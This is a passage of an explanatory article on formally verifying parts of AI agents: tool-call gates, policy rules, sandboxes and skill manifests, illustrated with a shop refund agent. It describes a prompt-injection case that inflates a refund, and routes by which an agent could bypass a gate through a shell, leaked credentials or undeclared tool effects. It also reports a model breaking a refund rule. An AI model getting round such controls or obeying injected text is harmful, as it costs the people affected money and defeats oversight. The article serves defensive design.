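# Formal verification of selected components in AI systems: which parts to verify and which properties to prove

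## What can be proved about an AI agent and its software

Formal verification means using machine-checked mathematics to prove that a program or a set of rules has a stated property in every case the assumptions cover. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model is a language model whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, so little can be proved about it. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that passes the model's requests to tools, checks permissions, filters outputs and isolates processes. Some of its parts are small enough to specify exactly. These parts also matter for the agent's consequences, because the model's output changes nothing in the outside world until a tool acts on it.

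### One tool call, step by step

One example is an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It has three tools: one looks up an order, one refunds it and one sends an email. A customer writes that the jug in order 7141 arrived broken and asks for the $60 back.

The program that runs the loop gives the *model* the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a description of each tool. The model answers with text, and to use a tool it must write a request in a fixed form, known as a tool call. For example, the airline-agent prompt in *The Verifier Tax* (2026) requires a JSON object (JSON is a common text format for structured data) containing the tool's name and arguments, with no other text around it. In our example, the model first requests a lookup of order 7141, and the program adds the order record to the conversation. In the next round, the model requests a refund of 60.00 on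 that order.

The *output parser* turns this text into data: a tool name, an order number and an amount. Later steps rely on this data, so if the parser produces cents and the tool expects dollars, every later check applies to the wrong amount. Before the tool runs, the *gate* receives the parsed call and allows or denies it according to a set of rules, the *policy*. The gate and the policy are separate because the shop will change its rules far more often than the code that applies them. If the gate allows the call, the *tool* contacts the payment service and records the refund in the shop's database. The model then drafts an email to the customer. This is a second tool call and takes the same route, except that an *output filter* also scans the text for content such as card numbers or another customer's address.

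Two more components, the *sandbox* and the *operating system*, lie underneath. The sandbox is the closed environment in which the loop and any code the model generates run. The operating system separates the sandbox's processes, files and network connections from the rest of the machine. In the cloud design that Brooker describes, the agent can reach outside the sandbox only through the gate, because the sandbox blocks all other network traffic.

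### The refund rule

Brooker also supplies a convenient rule, which serves as the running example from here on: a refund may not exceed the purchase price, and each order is refunded at most once. To prove anything about it, someone must first write it as a condition over the call and the stored state. Let refund(o, a) be a call to refund the amount a on order o, and let s be the state of the shop's database at that moment. Then:

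```
allow(refund(o, a), s)  ⇔  o ∈ orders(s)
                           ∧ 0 < a ≤ price(s, o)
                           ∧ ¬ refunded(s, o)
```

The order must exist, the amount must be positive and no larger than the recorded price, and the order must not already be marked as refunded. The requirement that the amount be positive is missing from the English sentence. To write the formula, someone has to work out what a refund of minus $60 would do.

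The condition covers one call, but the shop wants a guarantee about all calls, in any order, for as long as the system runs. Proving this requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Here the invariant is that every order has had at most one refund, the total paid back is at most the price, and an order without a refund mark has had no refund. At the start there are no refunds, so the invariant holds. When the gate allows a refund on order o, the mark is absent, so by the invariant o has had no refund. After the payment, o has had one refund, of no more than its price, and the mark is set. No other order changes, so the invariant still holds. The proof assumes that the recorded price never falls, that nothing erases the mark, and that the check, the payment and the marking happen as one indivisible step.

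It also depends on where the price comes from. If the refund tool took the price as a third argument, which the model fills in, a customer could write in the message that the jug cost $600. This would be a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads, meant to redirect its actions). The model might then request a $600 refund and enter $600 as the price. The condition a ≤ price would hold and the proof would remain valid, but the shop would lose $540. The price therefore has to come from the order record, which the model cannot write to.

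Several recent systems follow this principle. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer wants a refund sent to a Mastercard. The card is a valid payment method on the customer's profile, so a general check passes, but the refund rule checks the order's payment history and rejects the call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) notes that the log of earlier calls may not contain the order's details, which is a reason to consult stored state instead. In its experiments, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a frontier model, broke a rule on refund destinations that appeared only in the model's instructions. For an airline agent, *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that the refund amount derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This requirement alone is weaker than a bound on the amount, because ten times the recorded price also derives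 from the record.

### What a proof adds to a test

A test runs the program on chosen inputs. If amounts and prices are in whole cents up to $10,000, there are a trillion pairs to try, and the order in which calls arrive adds more cases. A proof treats the amount and the price as symbols and covers all the pairs at once. The difference matters most against an adversary, who looks for untested cases. Anderson (1972) wrote in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, that if a "tiger team" (a group of experts hired to break into a system) fails, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. Amazon Web Services (AWS) came to a similar view of ordinary bugs, and slides from AWS (2023) quote an earlier company paper that found testing inadequate for subtle errors.

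Tests are still useful, partly because they take less effort than proofs. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes using generated tests to reject faulty policy code before the proof begins. Tests can also expose a bad specification, the precise statement of what is to be proved. A proof is only as good as its specification. A vacuous specification, such as a rule that limits refunds only on orders with a negative price, is easy to prove but rules out nothing.

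### The main tools

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings and similar data can be satisfied. To prove that no refund exceeds the price, an engineer writes a formula describing a call that the policy allows and whose amount exceeds the price. If the formula has no solution, the rule holds for every call. If it has one, the solver can return the values that break the rule. Brooker's sample policy, written in the policy language Cedar, permits a refund when the caller carries the right tag and the amount is below 500. It does not check the amount against the order, so a solver would readily find a violation such as a refund of $499 on a $60 jug. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), an agent sends a formula to the solver Z3 and learns whether it can be satisfied, with satisfying values on request. Each run has a 30-second limit, and a run that reaches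 it leaves the question undecided.

A model checker works from a simplified description of a system (a "model", but not a language model) and explores every state the system can reach. This makes it good at finding timing errors. Suppose two refund calls for order 7141 arrive together, both find no refund mark, and both pay. Testers may never hit that overlap, but a model checker tries every possible order of the calls' steps and prints the sequence that fails. Engineers at AWS have used formal specification and model checking since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*. They mainly used TLA+, a language that Brooker and Desai credit to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*. The result applies to the description, and the running code may still differ from it.

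With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI system writes the proof and the software checks each step. This suits statements that cover an unlimited number of cases, such as the invariant above, which applies to any number of orders and any sequence of calls. Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, explained in an interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), that although Lean is a large program, trusting a proof requires trusting only its kernel, the part that does the checking. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which are themselves verified.

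Program verifiers such as Dafny work on the code directly. The programmer writes a precondition (what must hold before a function runs) and a postcondition (what must hold afterwards). The verifier then derives formulas that, if true, mean the code meets this specification, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. For the gate's refund check, the postcondition would be that the function returns "allow" only when the three-part condition holds. In work by He and colleagues, Dafny checks an agent's planned sequence of tool calls before the first one runs, and a monitor checks every call in case the model departs from the plan. The method also works at industrial scale. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how AWS spent four years rebuilding its authorization engine in Dafny so that it behaves the same as the old one, which AWS invoked a billion times per second.

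### Kinds of property

What a proof can establish depends on the kind of claim. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a safety property as one stipulating that some bad thing never happens. If the bad thing does happen, it happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. For example, "No order is refunded twice" is a safety property, and it is violated at the moment of the second payment. Safety properties are usually proved with an invariant like the one above.

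A liveness property says that some good thing eventually happens, and no finite part of a run can rule it out. For the refund agent, one such property is that every customer who asks for a refund eventually receives either the money or a refusal. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Both kinds are needed because a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the newsletter Computer Things points out. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a case in which its software turned the instruction to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation into a rule requiring authentication before any tool could be used, including the two tools that perform authentication. Enforcing that rule would have blocked all refunds, including proper ones.

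Some properties are about how several runs of a program compare. Suppose the shop wants the emails to one customer to reveal nothing about another customer's orders. Checking this requires comparing each email with the one that would have been sent if the other customer's data had been different. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave such properties that name and showed that refinement does not always preserve them. Refinement is a proof that each step of a concrete program matches a step that an abstract specification permits. It does preserve safety properties of single runs. For example, a specification might permit a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, chosen at random. The possible outputs are then the same whatever the secret is. A program that always prints the secret bit refines this specification but reveals the secret.

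The distinction limits what a gate can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised what a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs, and Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result as showing that only safety properties can be enforced this way. A gate that can only watch and block can therefore stop the second refund but can't ensure that the first one arrives.

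Properties can also be divided into boundary properties, which can be stated over tool calls, their arguments, their recorded effects and the system's state, and content properties, which depend on what the agent's text means. The eight written instructions for the refund agent in *trajectory-judge* (2026) include both kinds. One requires the agent to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, which a program can verify by comparing two numbers. Another requires it to assert in its reply only what its observations support. None of the tools above can check this content property until someone finds a formal stand-in for the reply's meaning.

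### The reference monitor

The idea of verifying a small part of a system instead of the whole predates AI agents by half a century. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its checks could not be trusted. It must run on every access, and any program exempt from it counts as part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough to analyze completely, so that it can be proved correct. Only a small part of the operating system would then need such a proof.

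Existing systems did not meet this standard. The hardware of one Honeywell machine confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse.

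By 1975 security engineers had names for two of these ideas. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized, during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. It also means being suspicious of remembered answers, because a gate that stored "order 7141 has no refund" to save time would let the second refund through. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple, so that people can feasibly inspect it line by line. Without that inspection, nobody would notice an unwanted path, because it causes no trouble in normal use.

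For an agent, complete mediation becomes the assumption, called effect exclusivity, that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the verified interface. If the sandbox also holds a password for the payment service, the theorem about the gate still holds but gives no protection, because the agent can bypass the gate. Anderson acknowledged needs that the monitor did not cover, including user identification, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. For the refund rule with a verified gate, it includes the parser, the refund tool, the price database, the sandbox, the operating system and the proof checker.

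Each item on that list is a candidate for the next proof, and so are the policy, the flow of customer data and the emails. Verified gates already exist and proofs are starting to require less effort, but working on one part still leaves less time for the others. Researchers disagree about which part to verify first when they can't verify everything.

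## The case for verifying the gate that every tool call passes

Many engineers who build agents would verify the gate first, because an agent affects the world only through its tools. Brooker, who works on agent safety at AWS, separates what an agent can say from what it can do, and proposes putting the agent in a "box", a deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and how it can use them.

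Brooker considers "outside" the most important word in that description. Training, careful prompts and context management also steer an agent, and Brooker credits them with improving its success rate and cost. But using them for safety means limiting the agent's reasoning, which reduces the flexibility people use agents for. A gate restricts the agent's tool calls without restricting its reasoning. If the gate applies the refund rule, the shop knows the most it can pay out on an order, whatever the model reads or decides.

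AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues for the same design on security grounds. It treats the model as an untrusted actor because a model can hallucinate harmful actions and does not reliably distinguish commands from data. The post also explains why AWS rejected the alternatives. Hard-coding the workflow removes the uncertainty but also most of the benefit of using a model. Relying mainly on human approval leads to approval fatigue. Checks inside each tool's code are more robust than prompts, but they end up scattered across many services and are hard to audit. A gate between the agent and its tools is a single checkpoint that engineers can verify separately from the application.

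In 2024, *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* proposed checking hard constraints before each action instead of trying to detect prompt injections. AWS now sells a service that makes such checks. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request against the customer's policies.

The argument holds even without an attacker. In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker compares an agent to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which keeps fetching water after the basin is full. Agents are persistent in the same way, and Brooker expects limits to matter more as models take on longer problems.

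Experiments also support placing a gate outside the model. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on four models against mock versions of two business systems, with and without such a gate. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, if a protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Over 3,621 trials, the gate cut the failure rate in the main comparison from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also cut the share of requests that the agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. Millstone and colleagues proved properties of their policy model but relied on tests to check that the code matched it. So a gate can be useful before anyone has verified its code, though a proof would also cover the calls that nobody tried.

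### A model that may do anything

Moon and Varshney (2026) turn this argument into a theorem in *Containment Verification*. They verify the agentic framework, the software that runs the loop and passes the model's requests to tools, rather than the model itself. They compare this approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

They begin by replacing the model with a procedure that has no body. Its Dafny declaration specifies only that it returns a value of type `Action`, so Dafny must prove the rest of the program safe for every value of that type. For the refund agent, the type might have three forms: look up an order, refund an amount on an order, and send a text to an address. The proof would have to hold even if the procedure returned a request to refund order 7141 a thousand times in a row, or a request for a refund of minus $60.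 It would therefore cover requests from a well-behaved model, a hijacked one or a random number generator.

Next, they describe the software twice, each time as a labelled transition system. Such a system has states, a starting state, actions the model can request, and boundary events, which are the effects on the outside world. A relation defines which event and next state can follow when a given action arrives in a given state. Rejecting an action also counts as a step, with an event that has no effect.

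The abstract system contains only what matters for safety. For the shop, this could be each order's price and whether the shop has refunded it. The concrete system follows the program more closely and includes its counters, history and early exits. Each system has a policy, written Π, that accepts or rejects a step based on the state before it, the action, the event and the state after it. The shop's policy would allow a payment on an order only if the amount is positive and no more than the price, and the order is marked as refunded after the step but not before.

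Three conditions tie the two systems together. Write m for abstract states and c for concrete ones, and let R relate states and Q relate events:

```
(R1)  R(m₀, c₀)
(R2)  if R(m, c) and the concrete system can step from c to c′
      on action a with event e, then the abstract system can step
      from m to some m′ on the same action a with some event d,
      where R(m′, c′) and Q(d, e)
(R3)  for every such pair of steps,
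      Π_abstract(m, a, d, m′)  ⇒  Π_concrete(c, a, e, c′)
```

R1 requires the starting states to correspond. R2 requires that, whatever the concrete system does in response to an action, the abstract system can do something corresponding in response to the same action. R3 ensures that safety carries over from the abstract system to the concrete one. For example, if the abstract system counts in dollars and the concrete one in cents, a careless choice of R and Q could match a permitted refund of $60 with a payment of 60,000 cents ($600), and the proof of R3 would then fail.

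The theorem assumes that the abstract system satisfies its policy at every step, for every possible sequence of actions, and that R1, R2 and R3 hold. Under these assumptions, the concrete system satisfies its own policy at every step, however the model chooses its actions.

The proof is by induction over the steps of any run of the concrete system, with any model. By R1, the two starting states correspond. Whenever the states correspond, R2 gives an abstract step that matches the next concrete step, and the new states correspond too. Repeating this builds a complete abstract run with exactly the actions the model chose. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, so each step of the abstract run is safe, and by R3 each step of the concrete run is safe too. The argument does not depend on how the model picks its actions. It also holds for a model that picks at random, because each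 run contains one definite sequence of choices.

Because the policy checks each step on its own, the theorem suits rules like the refund limit. It does not cover properties that compare different runs, which Clarkson and Schneider studied.

Extending the guarantee from the concrete system to the real world also requires effect exclusivity, which means that every outside effect has an event in the formal description. Moon and Varshney list what could break this assumption, including direct Python calls, open access to files or the network, and faults in the operating system or hardware. Operators have to secure this condition by other means, such as the network controls in Brooker's cloud design. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. The summary of that advice by AWS News Feed (2026) includes restricting general-purpose tools such as the bash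 command shell, so that agents cannot bypass the servers that offer the controlled tools. AWS's gateway also omits tools that the policy would always deny from the list that the agent sees, but as Millstone and colleagues note, a hidden tool that remains callable still needs a check when a call arrives.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent as a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the action determines which node runs next. The verified interface has four types of action. The policy restricts which files the agent may read, which tools it may call, and how many steps it may take. Dafny uses this policy to prove three invariants about the recorded run: every path the agent read starts with a chosen workspace folder, every tool it called is on an allowlist, and the step count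 never exceeds a fixed limit.

These are modest properties. The first invariant constrains only how a path begins. The path `/work/../private` begins with `/work` but leads out of that folder, so if the program compares only the text, another part of the program would have to resolve paths first. The second constrains only which tool the agent called, so a $600 refund on a $60 jug would satisfy it if the refund tool were on the list. The theorem allows stricter policies, including conditions on arguments, but someone has to write and prove them.

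AI did most of the proof work. Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which Claude models explore the source code, write the specification and repair failed proofs. The step that writes the safety property sees the interface but not the implementation, so it can't just restate what the code already does. Before the final proof, the specification must parse and pass type checking within 30 seconds. Two damaged versions of the proof must also fail, one with its invariant stripped out and one with a plausible mistake added. (These checks still let through a rule that held only because it applied to an empty list.)

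The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny proved every obligation in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path through the graph, so a team could recheck the proof after every change to the code. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, and letting the property-writing step see the code raised the total by 25 to 56%.

The trusted base excludes the model, its training and its prompts. It still contains:

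- the policy itself, and the relations R and Q
- the parser that turns the model's text into an action, and the small piece of code that hands the action to the verified loop
- the Dafny verifier, and the compiler that translates the verified loop into Python
- effect exclusivity, and with it the sandbox and everything beneath it

The formal description also leaves out timing and concurrency, so the proof doesn't cover overlapping refund calls. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled Python on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

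They argue that this guarantee does not weaken as models improve, because it depends on ordinary code matching its specification. This holds for requests that go through the interface, but a more capable model may be better at finding a gap in effect exclusivity, which is an assumption about everything around the verified code.

### Does it work beyond a tiny example?

An interface with four types of action is far smaller than a working agent's. Moon and Varshney agree that the method still has to be shown to scale in practice to dozens of action types with more complicated logic. No one has yet published such a proof for a large framework, but verified gates have become larger.

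In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a gate in Lean and wrote policies for simulated retail, airline and telecom agents. The policies cover 43 tools with 45 rules in 583 lines. A rule can depend on earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that, for every history of events, the gate allows a call exactly when the policy's formal meaning permits it. Lean checks the proofs once, when engineers build the policy, so nothing has to be proved while the agent runs.

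The proof also covers missing data. If a database fault wiped the refund mark and the program read a missing mark as "no", the condition ¬refunded(s, o) in the refund rule would evaluate to true. The Lean gate treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call.

In tests with five Qwen models, agents without the gate executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with the gate executed none. The theorem predicts this zero, since a forbidden call here means one that the gate denies. A more independent measure is the share of conversations in which a language-model judge found a breach of the original written policy. That share fell from 9.7% to 6.5% when the gate also reported to the agent which rule it had broken. Task success changed little, from 72.7% to 70.9%.

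On a second benchmark, which tests agents against prompt injections, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the gate ran there with read-only permissions, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection came from forbidding changes. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely need changes. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and agents completed legitimate tasks about as often as before.

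*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a gate that can also prevent overlapping refunds. Its compiled Lean core handles one call at a time and deducts from the agent's quota before the tool runs. With a quota of one refund per order, the gate would refuse a second request even if the first payment were still in progress. If that payment failed, however, the quota would stay used up and the gate would refuse a retry. The shop would never pay twice, but a customer with a genuine claim might have to wait for a person to step in. The gate also relies on unproved Python code to translate the policy and pass calls to and from the core.

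Both projects verify only the decision to allow or deny a tool call, and trust the code that supplies the state of the world for that decision. Moon and Varshney verified the whole loop for PocketFlow, but verifying only the decision may be more practical for a large system.

### The tool interface decides how much a proof is worth

Suppose the shop replaces its three tools with one, `run(command)`, which passes a line of text to a shell. The theorem still holds, but it is nearly worthless because every string is a valid argument, and the gate can no longer compare an amount with a price. The gate would have to work out what the command will do. Blocking the word "refund" would not help, because the agent could write a script in one call and run it under another name in the next. Even a short command such as `make` runs whatever instructions it finds in a file. *Flowsh* (2026) explains that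 the effects of shell commands depend on the context in which they run, so a program cannot reliably predict them.

Moon and Varshney conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's designer chooses. If the only way to move money is a tool that takes an order number and an amount, an agent cannot request a transfer to a stranger's account, so the gate never has to block one. The interface is therefore worth designing and verifying in its own right.

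*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that almost every attempt to read stored data on Unix-like systems goes through one system call, whereas different agent tools reach files and the network by different routes. A malicious add-on could even change the list of folders the shell searches for programs, replacing a trusted tool with a compromised one. The paper recommends a fixed register of tools, checks on their arguments, and narrow interfaces for file writes, network access, shell execution and credential use.

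A narrow interface helps only if the tool behind it behaves as described. Shivakumar and colleagues tested a batch tool whose registration omitted some of its effects, and their monitor allowed an undeclared deletion. Brooker states the same condition in a footnote but thinks much of the work is done, because cloud services are already designed with malicious clients in mind.

### Proving that a skill does only what it declares

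The condition is harder to meet for skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A skill can come with a manifest, a list of the capabilities it needs, such as reading certain files or contacting a certain website. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes how to prove that a skill stays within its manifest. It separates the scripts, which are ordinary code, from the model that reads the instructions. Like Moon and Varshney, Metere assumes that the model may request anything.

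Metere checks the scripts with static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The analyser uses summaries of values, such as "any path in the cache folder", to collect every effect that the script could have. The result may include effects that never occur, but it must not omit one that can. If a script generates new code and runs it, the analyser has to include every possible effect, and the skill fails the check. When the model makes requests, the function that carries them out accepts only capabilities in the manifest. A solver then searches for any sequence of up to about 100 requests that changes something in the outside world without a matching entry in the audit log.

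Metere's worked example is a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. Its manifest declares network access and read access to a cache folder. The analysis finds that the script also writes to that folder, so the operator must extend the manifest or change the script. A mismatch like this is easy to miss in manual review, and scripts tend to change faster than their manifests.

The software that Metere released is weaker than the method. It searches scripts for text patterns, so it could miss an effect that a programmer wrote in an unusual way. It also has no solver and lists the possible request sequences one by one. The example skill ends up with three capabilities, so counting "anything else" there are four kinds of request and about 10⁶⁰ sequences of length 100. Metere estimates that listing is practical only for sequences of up to eight requests. The definition also has a gap,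 because it counts a capability as used even if the gate denied the request, and nothing stops the model from requesting an undeclared one. The methods can show only that no undeclared capability takes effect.

A manifest is also a coarse specification. A skill that declares refunds and issues only refunds complies with it, even if it refunds the wrong order. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the model may also follow only part of a skill's instructions or go beyond them, and suggests checking each use of a skill at its boundary, with typed arguments and conditions that must hold before and after. After a refund, for example, the check could confirm that the database shows exactly one refund on the order, for the approved amount.

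### Agents that need a shell

The more serious objection is that many useful agents need a shell. Programmers build and test code on the command line, and *Flowsh* adds that office work increasingly depends on it too, for searching files, converting PDFs and processing data. Sankar and colleagues' gate stops shell commands because it cannot model their effects. On the prompt-injection benchmark, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools of this kind. Stopping such calls is safe, but a coding agent under this gate could do very little.

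One reply is that agents often need the convenience of a shell more than its full power. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compares several interfaces, including one in which the model writes a short Python program over a catalogue of typed tools. The program can chain calls, loop over them and run them in parallel, but it has no shell and can act only through those tools. A gate can then check each call inside the program as if the model had made it directly.

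The other reply is to allow the shell but confine it. In Brooker's cloud design, the agent may run any code inside the sandbox, because the sandbox's network traffic can go only to the gate. A shell command there can delete the sandbox's own files, but it cannot refund an order without going through the gate. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) similarly combines static analysis of a skill's code before installation with a sandbox for operations that the code constructs as it runs.

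Confinement works well when everything valuable is outside the sandbox. This is true of the refund agent but not of a coding agent on a programmer's laptop, where the files are valuable. Brooker leaves local agents for later posts. The programmer could give the agent a copy of the code and make publishing the changes a tool call, but the gate would then receive new code, whose effects are as hard to predict as those of a shell command. *Flowsh* instead controls the flow of information in the shell itself.

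Confinement also makes security depend more on the sandbox, which usually hasn't been formally verified. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let users gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for almost a decade. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* reports that the company's teams have formally verified key security-critical elements of Firecracker, which isolates its customers' agents in small virtual machines. For an agent with a shell, further proofs about the sandbox may be more useful than further proofs about the gate.

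For an agent with narrow tools, the policy is more likely to be the weak point. Sankar and colleagues drafted their rules with an AI tool and corrected them by hand, and they acknowledge that their proofs would not catch a mistake made at that stage.

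## The case for proving things about the rules themselves

A verified gate applies whatever rules it receives, so a proof about the gate is worth little if the rules are wrong. Some engineers therefore verify the rules first. Rules are short enough for a solver to analyse completely, they change often, and language models write a growing share of them.

Ordinary bug-hunting is of little use for checking rules. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) explains that a memory error can crash a program, so an automated search can recognise it without knowing what the program is for. But one user reading another user's record is a defect only if some policy forbids it. Any check on the rules therefore needs some statement of what they should do, even if it is only that each rule should have an effect.

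### Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language that AWS developed for authorization and uses in AgentCore, its service for running agents. A Cedar policy consists of `permit` and `forbid` rules. Cedar denies every request by default. It allows a request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The shop's refund rule could look like this, with money in cents:

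```
permit (principal, action == Action::"RefundOrder", resource)
when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= resource.price &&
  !resource.refunded
};
```

Here the resource is the order. The program that calls Cedar supplies the order's price and refund mark from the database, and only the amount comes from the model's tool call. The rule can limit that amount, but it can't check whether it matches what the customer asked for.

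Cedar has no loops and cannot change stored state, so evaluation always ends, and each rule is a condition on the request and the data supplied with it. A rule that depends on earlier calls works only if the surrounding program records them and passes the record in.

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved properties of it, for example that a matching forbid rule always leads to a denial. The production engine is a separate program in Rust, and no one has proved that it matches the model. Instead, the developers use differential testing, in which they run both versions on large numbers of randomly generated policies and requests and investigate any disagreement. So even when something has been proved about a Cedar policy, the evidence that the production engine applies the policy correctly comes from testing.

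### From a policy to a formula

To analyse a policy, a solver needs a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. If the permit rules are P₁ to Pₘ, the forbid rules are F₁ to Fₙ, and r is a request, the formula is:

```
allow(r) = (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₙ(r))
```

For the refund rule, let a be the amount, p the price and f the refund mark. The query for an allowed refund above the price is then:

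```
(a > 0 ∧ a ≤ p ∧ ¬f) ∧ a > p
```

There is no solution, because a can't be both at most p and greater than p. Now suppose the shop adds another permit rule, which lets platinum customers have up to $50 back as a gesture of goodwill. The rule looks harmless on its own, but the query becomes:

```
((a > 0 ∧ a ≤ p ∧ ¬f) ∨ (platinum ∧ a ≤ 5000)) ∧ a > p
```

The solver can now return a case in which a platinum customer gets a $50 refund on a $20 order. The new rule also allows a second refund on the same order.

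The shop could have prevented the oversized refund by writing the limit as a forbid rule. Adding a permit rule can only widen what a policy allows, while a forbid rule can only narrow it. A rule that forbids a > p adds ¬(a > p) to the formula, so no permit rule added later can break the limit.

This protection can fail if a rule causes an error during evaluation, because Cedar skips that rule. Skipping a permit rule is safe, but skipping a forbid rule can let through a request that the rule would have blocked. Checking the policy against a schema, which lists the available actions and the type of each piece of data, rules out most such errors. Vatsa and colleagues add a query to prove that the policy never causes an error on the requests they check.

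AWS publishes a symbolic compiler that translates Cedar policies into these formulas for a solver, so engineers don't have to write them by hand. It also publishes Cedar Analysis, a command-line tool that compares policy sets and looks for logical errors.

### A small edit to a discount rule

AWS gives an example of an edit whose effect is easy to misjudge. An agent may issue refunds under $500. It may also apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 units, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An administrator then changes the exception so that it blocks the discount only if the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 units. The edit allows the discount on more orders, although the extra condition makes the rule seem stricter.

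Let q be the number of units, and let L be true if the order includes limited-edition products. The old and new discount rules are:

```
old(q, L) = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L
new(q, L) = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)
```

To compare them, the solver looks for requests that only one version allows. A request that only the new version allows satisfies new ∧ ¬old. It must have at least 50 units, or the new rule would not match, and it must include limited-edition products, or the old rule would have matched too. The new rule limits such orders to 200 units, so the solutions are exactly the limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 units. AWS gives an order for 73 units as its example.

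In the other direction, old ∧ ¬new has no solution. The old rule requires an order without limited-edition products, and the new rule allows every such order of at least 50 units. The edit therefore kept every order the old rule allowed and added 151 order sizes. Cedar Analysis reports that the discount policy is now "more permissive" and that the refund policy is "equivalent". The administrator decides whether the 73-unit order should get a discount.

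Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar tool for another rule language, the Common Expression Language. In its example, an AI agent tidies up a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 in production and drops a pair of parentheses. The new rule looks almost the same, but it also allows port 443 outside production, and the solver returns that case. Google doesn't rely on tests because an agent may fit its policy to the existing tests and still fail on other inputs.

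### Rules that allow everything, nothing or the opposite

A comparison requires a trusted earlier version. A new policy has none, so AgentCore checks it for faults that hardly any author would want. An administrator describes in plain language which tools the agent may call and under what conditions, and a language model translates the description into Cedar. AgentCore generates a schema from the tools' descriptions and uses it to reject rules that refer to nonexistent tools or parameters. The solver then examines each rule, and the model uses the findings to make corrections. AWS reports that this loop makes the translations significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

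Its examples show how the solver finds three such faults:

- A rule allows refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum, because the author wrote "and" instead of "or". The condition has no solution, so the rule allows nothing.
- A rule allows a discount if the order has at least 100 units, or fewer than 100 units, or comes from a platinum customer. The negation of this condition has no solution, so the rule allows every discount.
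- A permit rule covers gold customers' refunds under $100, while a forbid rule covers refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. No request satisfies the permit rule without also satisfying the forbid rule, so the permit rule never takes effect.

The solver can find conflicts only by analysing the rules together. AgentCore therefore checks the whole set when an administrator tries to attach it to a gateway, and blocks the attachment if the check finds an error.

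Brooker's sample rule, which permits refunds below 500 regardless of the order's price, would pass all of these checks because it allows some refunds, denies others and conflicts with nothing. To expose its flaw, someone has to state that refunds must not exceed the price. Google's tool lets policy authors write such statements next to the rules. In one example, the author states that the policy must deny any unapproved request that does not come from an administrator. The solver finds that the policy still lets a privileged program into production without approval.

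### Keeping new permissions inside an approved set

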